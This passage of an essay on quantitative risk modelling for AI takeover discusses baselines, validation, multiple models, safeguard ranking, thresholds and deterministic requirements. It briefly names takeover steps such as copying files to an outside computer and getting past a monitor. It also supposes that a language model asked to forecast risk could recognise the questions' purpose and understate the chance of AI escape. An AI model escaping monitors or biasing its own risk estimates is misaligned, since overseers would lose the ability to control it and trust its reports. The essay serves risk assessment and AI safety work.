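The third step of the method, the baseline, causes the most trouble. The cyber models treat AI as multiplying a risk that already exists. Barrett, Murray and colleagues admit that this fails for an attack nobody currently attempts, because the numbers of attackers and attempts are both zero, and any multiple of zero is zero. An analyst modelling takeover would have to supply the absolute numbers from judgement. They also say that an entirely new kind of threat would need a different approach.

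Even in cybersecurity, recorded attacks have been far smaller than a catastrophe. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page summarises a July 2026 report by Matthew van der Merwe on attacks on the US power grid. He considers a blackout that affects around 100 million people for about a week, which would be about 10,000 times as disruptive as any recorded cyberattack on a grid. Data on small attacks provide little evidence about whether one that large is possible.

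The method probably doesn't apply to a gradual loss of control. Murray and colleagues don't claim it works for diffuse risks that depend on effects building up over time.

### Checking a model without outcomes

Models of catastrophic AI risk can't be checked against outcomes in the way an insurer can check a model of flood risk against flood records. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, explain that validating such a model would require observing the catastrophes it is meant to help people avoid.

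Rare events are hard to learn from even when they can be observed. In GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, John Halstead and Luca Righetti surveyed security experts and forecasters about worms, malicious programs that spread from computer to computer. The respondents' median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 was roughly three times as high when they assumed that AI had made elite hacking tools widely available. If the two estimates were 5 and 15 percent, a year without such a worm would have a 95 percent chance under the first and an 85 percent chance under the second, so it would hardly distinguish them. It would take about 27 years without such a worm to favour the lower estimate by 20 to 1. Both estimates would be out of date long before then, and the survey already predates the release of Claude Mythos.

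The workshop participants suggested some partial checks. One is to vary each input and see how much the result changes, since an error in an input that hardly affects the result matters little. Another is to ask a second group of experts for the inputs and see whether the same factors still rank as the most important.

Simple consistency tests can expose bad inputs. In the cyber study, the language model sometimes estimated that attackers would benefit less from an AI that could solve harder tasks, although the team had told it that this AI could also solve all the easier ones. One human expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently having overlooked it. But these tests show only whether a risk model is internally consistent, so a fault tree that omits the route an AI would take can still pass all of them.

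Experiments can test the estimates for individual steps. In an uplift study, for example, researchers give some novices access to an AI and others none, then compare how many complete a task. If experts had estimated that the AI would double the success rate at that step, the study could show they were wrong. For takeover, experiments can test steps such as copying files to an outside computer or getting past a monitor, but not the final steps.

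A model can also become wrong within a few months of being finished. Most current risk models represent one attack route against one fixed set of defences. Jackson and colleagues suggest recording the assumption and evidence behind each number, so that people can tell which numbers to revisit when something changes. Workshop participants generally preferred to update a model after events such as the release of a much more capable AI or a new kind of attack, rather than only at fixed dates. They also worried that the field has too few people to keep up.

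### Language models as experts

Few human experts understand both AI and the relevant danger, but Jackson and colleagues warn that replacing them with language models is circular, because the estimates come from the same kind of system whose danger they describe. A more capable model might also recognise the purpose of the questions and bias its answers.

The circularity is more serious for takeover than for cybercrime. A language model estimating the success of ransomware groups has no obvious stake in the answer. But a model with harmful goals would have a reason to understate the chance that such an AI could escape. Researchers could check its forecasts on questions with known answers, but good results wouldn't prove that it was honest about escape. Jackson and colleagues recommend combining such estimates with human oversight rather than ruling them out. For takeover, human experts should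 probably provide at least the inputs that matter most.

### Several models, and estimates that may be too low

The workshop participants largely agreed that the field needs several risk models. If models with different structures give similar answers, people can trust the answers more. If the answers differ, comparing the models can show which assumption is responsible. Jackson and colleagues also consider matching rankings of options more useful than matching totals. Two models might give very different estimates of annual damage but the same ranking of safeguards.

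In weather forecasting, researchers average several models and give more weight to those with a better record. Nobody can calculate such weights for models of AI takeover, because none of them has a record. The models may also be less independent than they look if their builders read the same papers and ask the same few experts. In that case, agreement between five models might provide little more evidence than one model's result.

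The participants also suggested that many current estimates are lower bounds, because they cover only some of the ways harm could occur. This is true only if the estimates for the scenarios they cover aren't too high. Suppose the modelled scenarios account for 40 percent of the true risk. If the experts overestimate each of them by a factor of three, the total comes to 120 percent of the true risk, even though the model omits most of that risk.

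### What each decision needs

In 1978, an outside review group chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis reported that it couldn't tell whether the accident probabilities in the *Reactor Safety Study* were too high or too low, but was certain that the stated margins of error were too small. The reviewers still wanted the NRC to use the study's method to direct its resources to the largest risks.

The reactor study drew on failure records for many components, such as pumps and valves. Anyone modelling an AI takeover has much less data, so the margins of error should be wider still. But the review's distinction between the method and the totals is still useful, because some decisions don't depend on the totals.

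| Decision | What the model has to get right | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Finding gaps in the defences | The causes and how they connect | Documents, incident reports and people who know the system |
| Choosing what to test | Which uncertain steps could change the conclusion | Rough ranges |
| Ranking safeguards | The order of their effects, including after the attacker responds | Tests of the safeguards, and agreement between different models |
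| Applying a risk threshold | The actual probability and harm | Well-calibrated estimates with a defensible upper limit |
| Declaring a system safe | Every important route, including those nobody has listed | All of the above, and some guarantee that doesn't depend on the list |

An analyst can find gaps without estimating probabilities. Several of OpenAI's restrictions relied on the same software service, which made that service a weak point however likely it was to fail. Wrongly suspecting a gap also does fairly little harm, since someone who knows the system can check it and dismiss it.

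Developers need probability estimates to choose what to test, but rough ones are enough. Suppose an AI has to complete two steps, and experts estimate its chance of success at 10 to 90 percent for the first and 40 to 50 percent for the second. If the second step's chance is 45 percent, the overall chance ranges from 4.5 to 40.5 percent, depending on the first. If the first step's chance is 50 percent, the overall chance ranges only from 20 to 25 percent, depending on the second, so the developer should test the first step. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, recommends writing threat scenarios that include the stages of the kill chain, partly because these scenarios provide realistic test cases.

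Ranking safeguards is harder, but many errors don't change the order. If an analyst overestimates the number of attacks tenfold, every safeguard looks ten times as valuable and the ranking stays the same. An error that affects only some safeguards can reverse the order. For example, a model that ignores an attacker's ability to switch routes can overvalue a safeguard that blocks only one. Agreement between several models on a ranking is therefore good evidence only if at least some of them account for how attackers respond to safeguards.

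A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a LessWrong post about SaferAI's method, guesses that asking security experts for the total risk would give a better estimate than building one up from benchmark scores. That may well be true, but a single number wouldn't show which step is the bottleneck or which safeguard to adopt. The detailed model is therefore probably more useful for ranking steps and safeguards than for measuring total risk.

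Applying a threshold requires an absolute number. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely must occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flight. Society has to choose such a limit, and a model can only help show whether a system meets it. Jackson and colleagues think that checking a system against a limit may call for conservative assumptions and upper-bound estimates, while lower bounds may be enough for setting priorities.

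A genuine lower bound can still support a decision to stop. If the limit is a 1 percent chance of catastrophe and the modeled scenarios add up to at least 3 percent, the missing scenarios can only raise the total. But if the modeled scenarios add up to 0.3 percent, the developer can't conclude that the system is below the limit. Existing models are therefore better suited to justifying a pause than a release.

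The absence of past takeovers can't fill the gap either. If the annual risk were constant, it would take about 3,000 years without a takeover to show with 95 percent confidence that it was below 0.1 percent. The risk is also unlikely to stay constant while AI improves.

Declaring a system safe also requires confidence that no important route is missing. Touzet and colleagues compared five fields, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that all of them supplement probabilities with deterministic requirements, which apply however unlikely the event is. For example, a regulator might require a reactor to survive a particular pipe break even with one of its emergency pumps not working.

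Engineers can meet such a requirement because they know how the reactor's parts work. Developers can't yet explain a neural network well enough to prove that it will never behave in a certain way. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI systems whose safety people can verify. Until then, a developer could apply deterministic requirements to the model's surroundings, for example by running it only on hardware with no physical connection to an outside network. This would give a firmer guarantee about some routes than any estimate of the model's behaviour, but it wouldn't cover other routes and would rule out many of the uses people want the model for.
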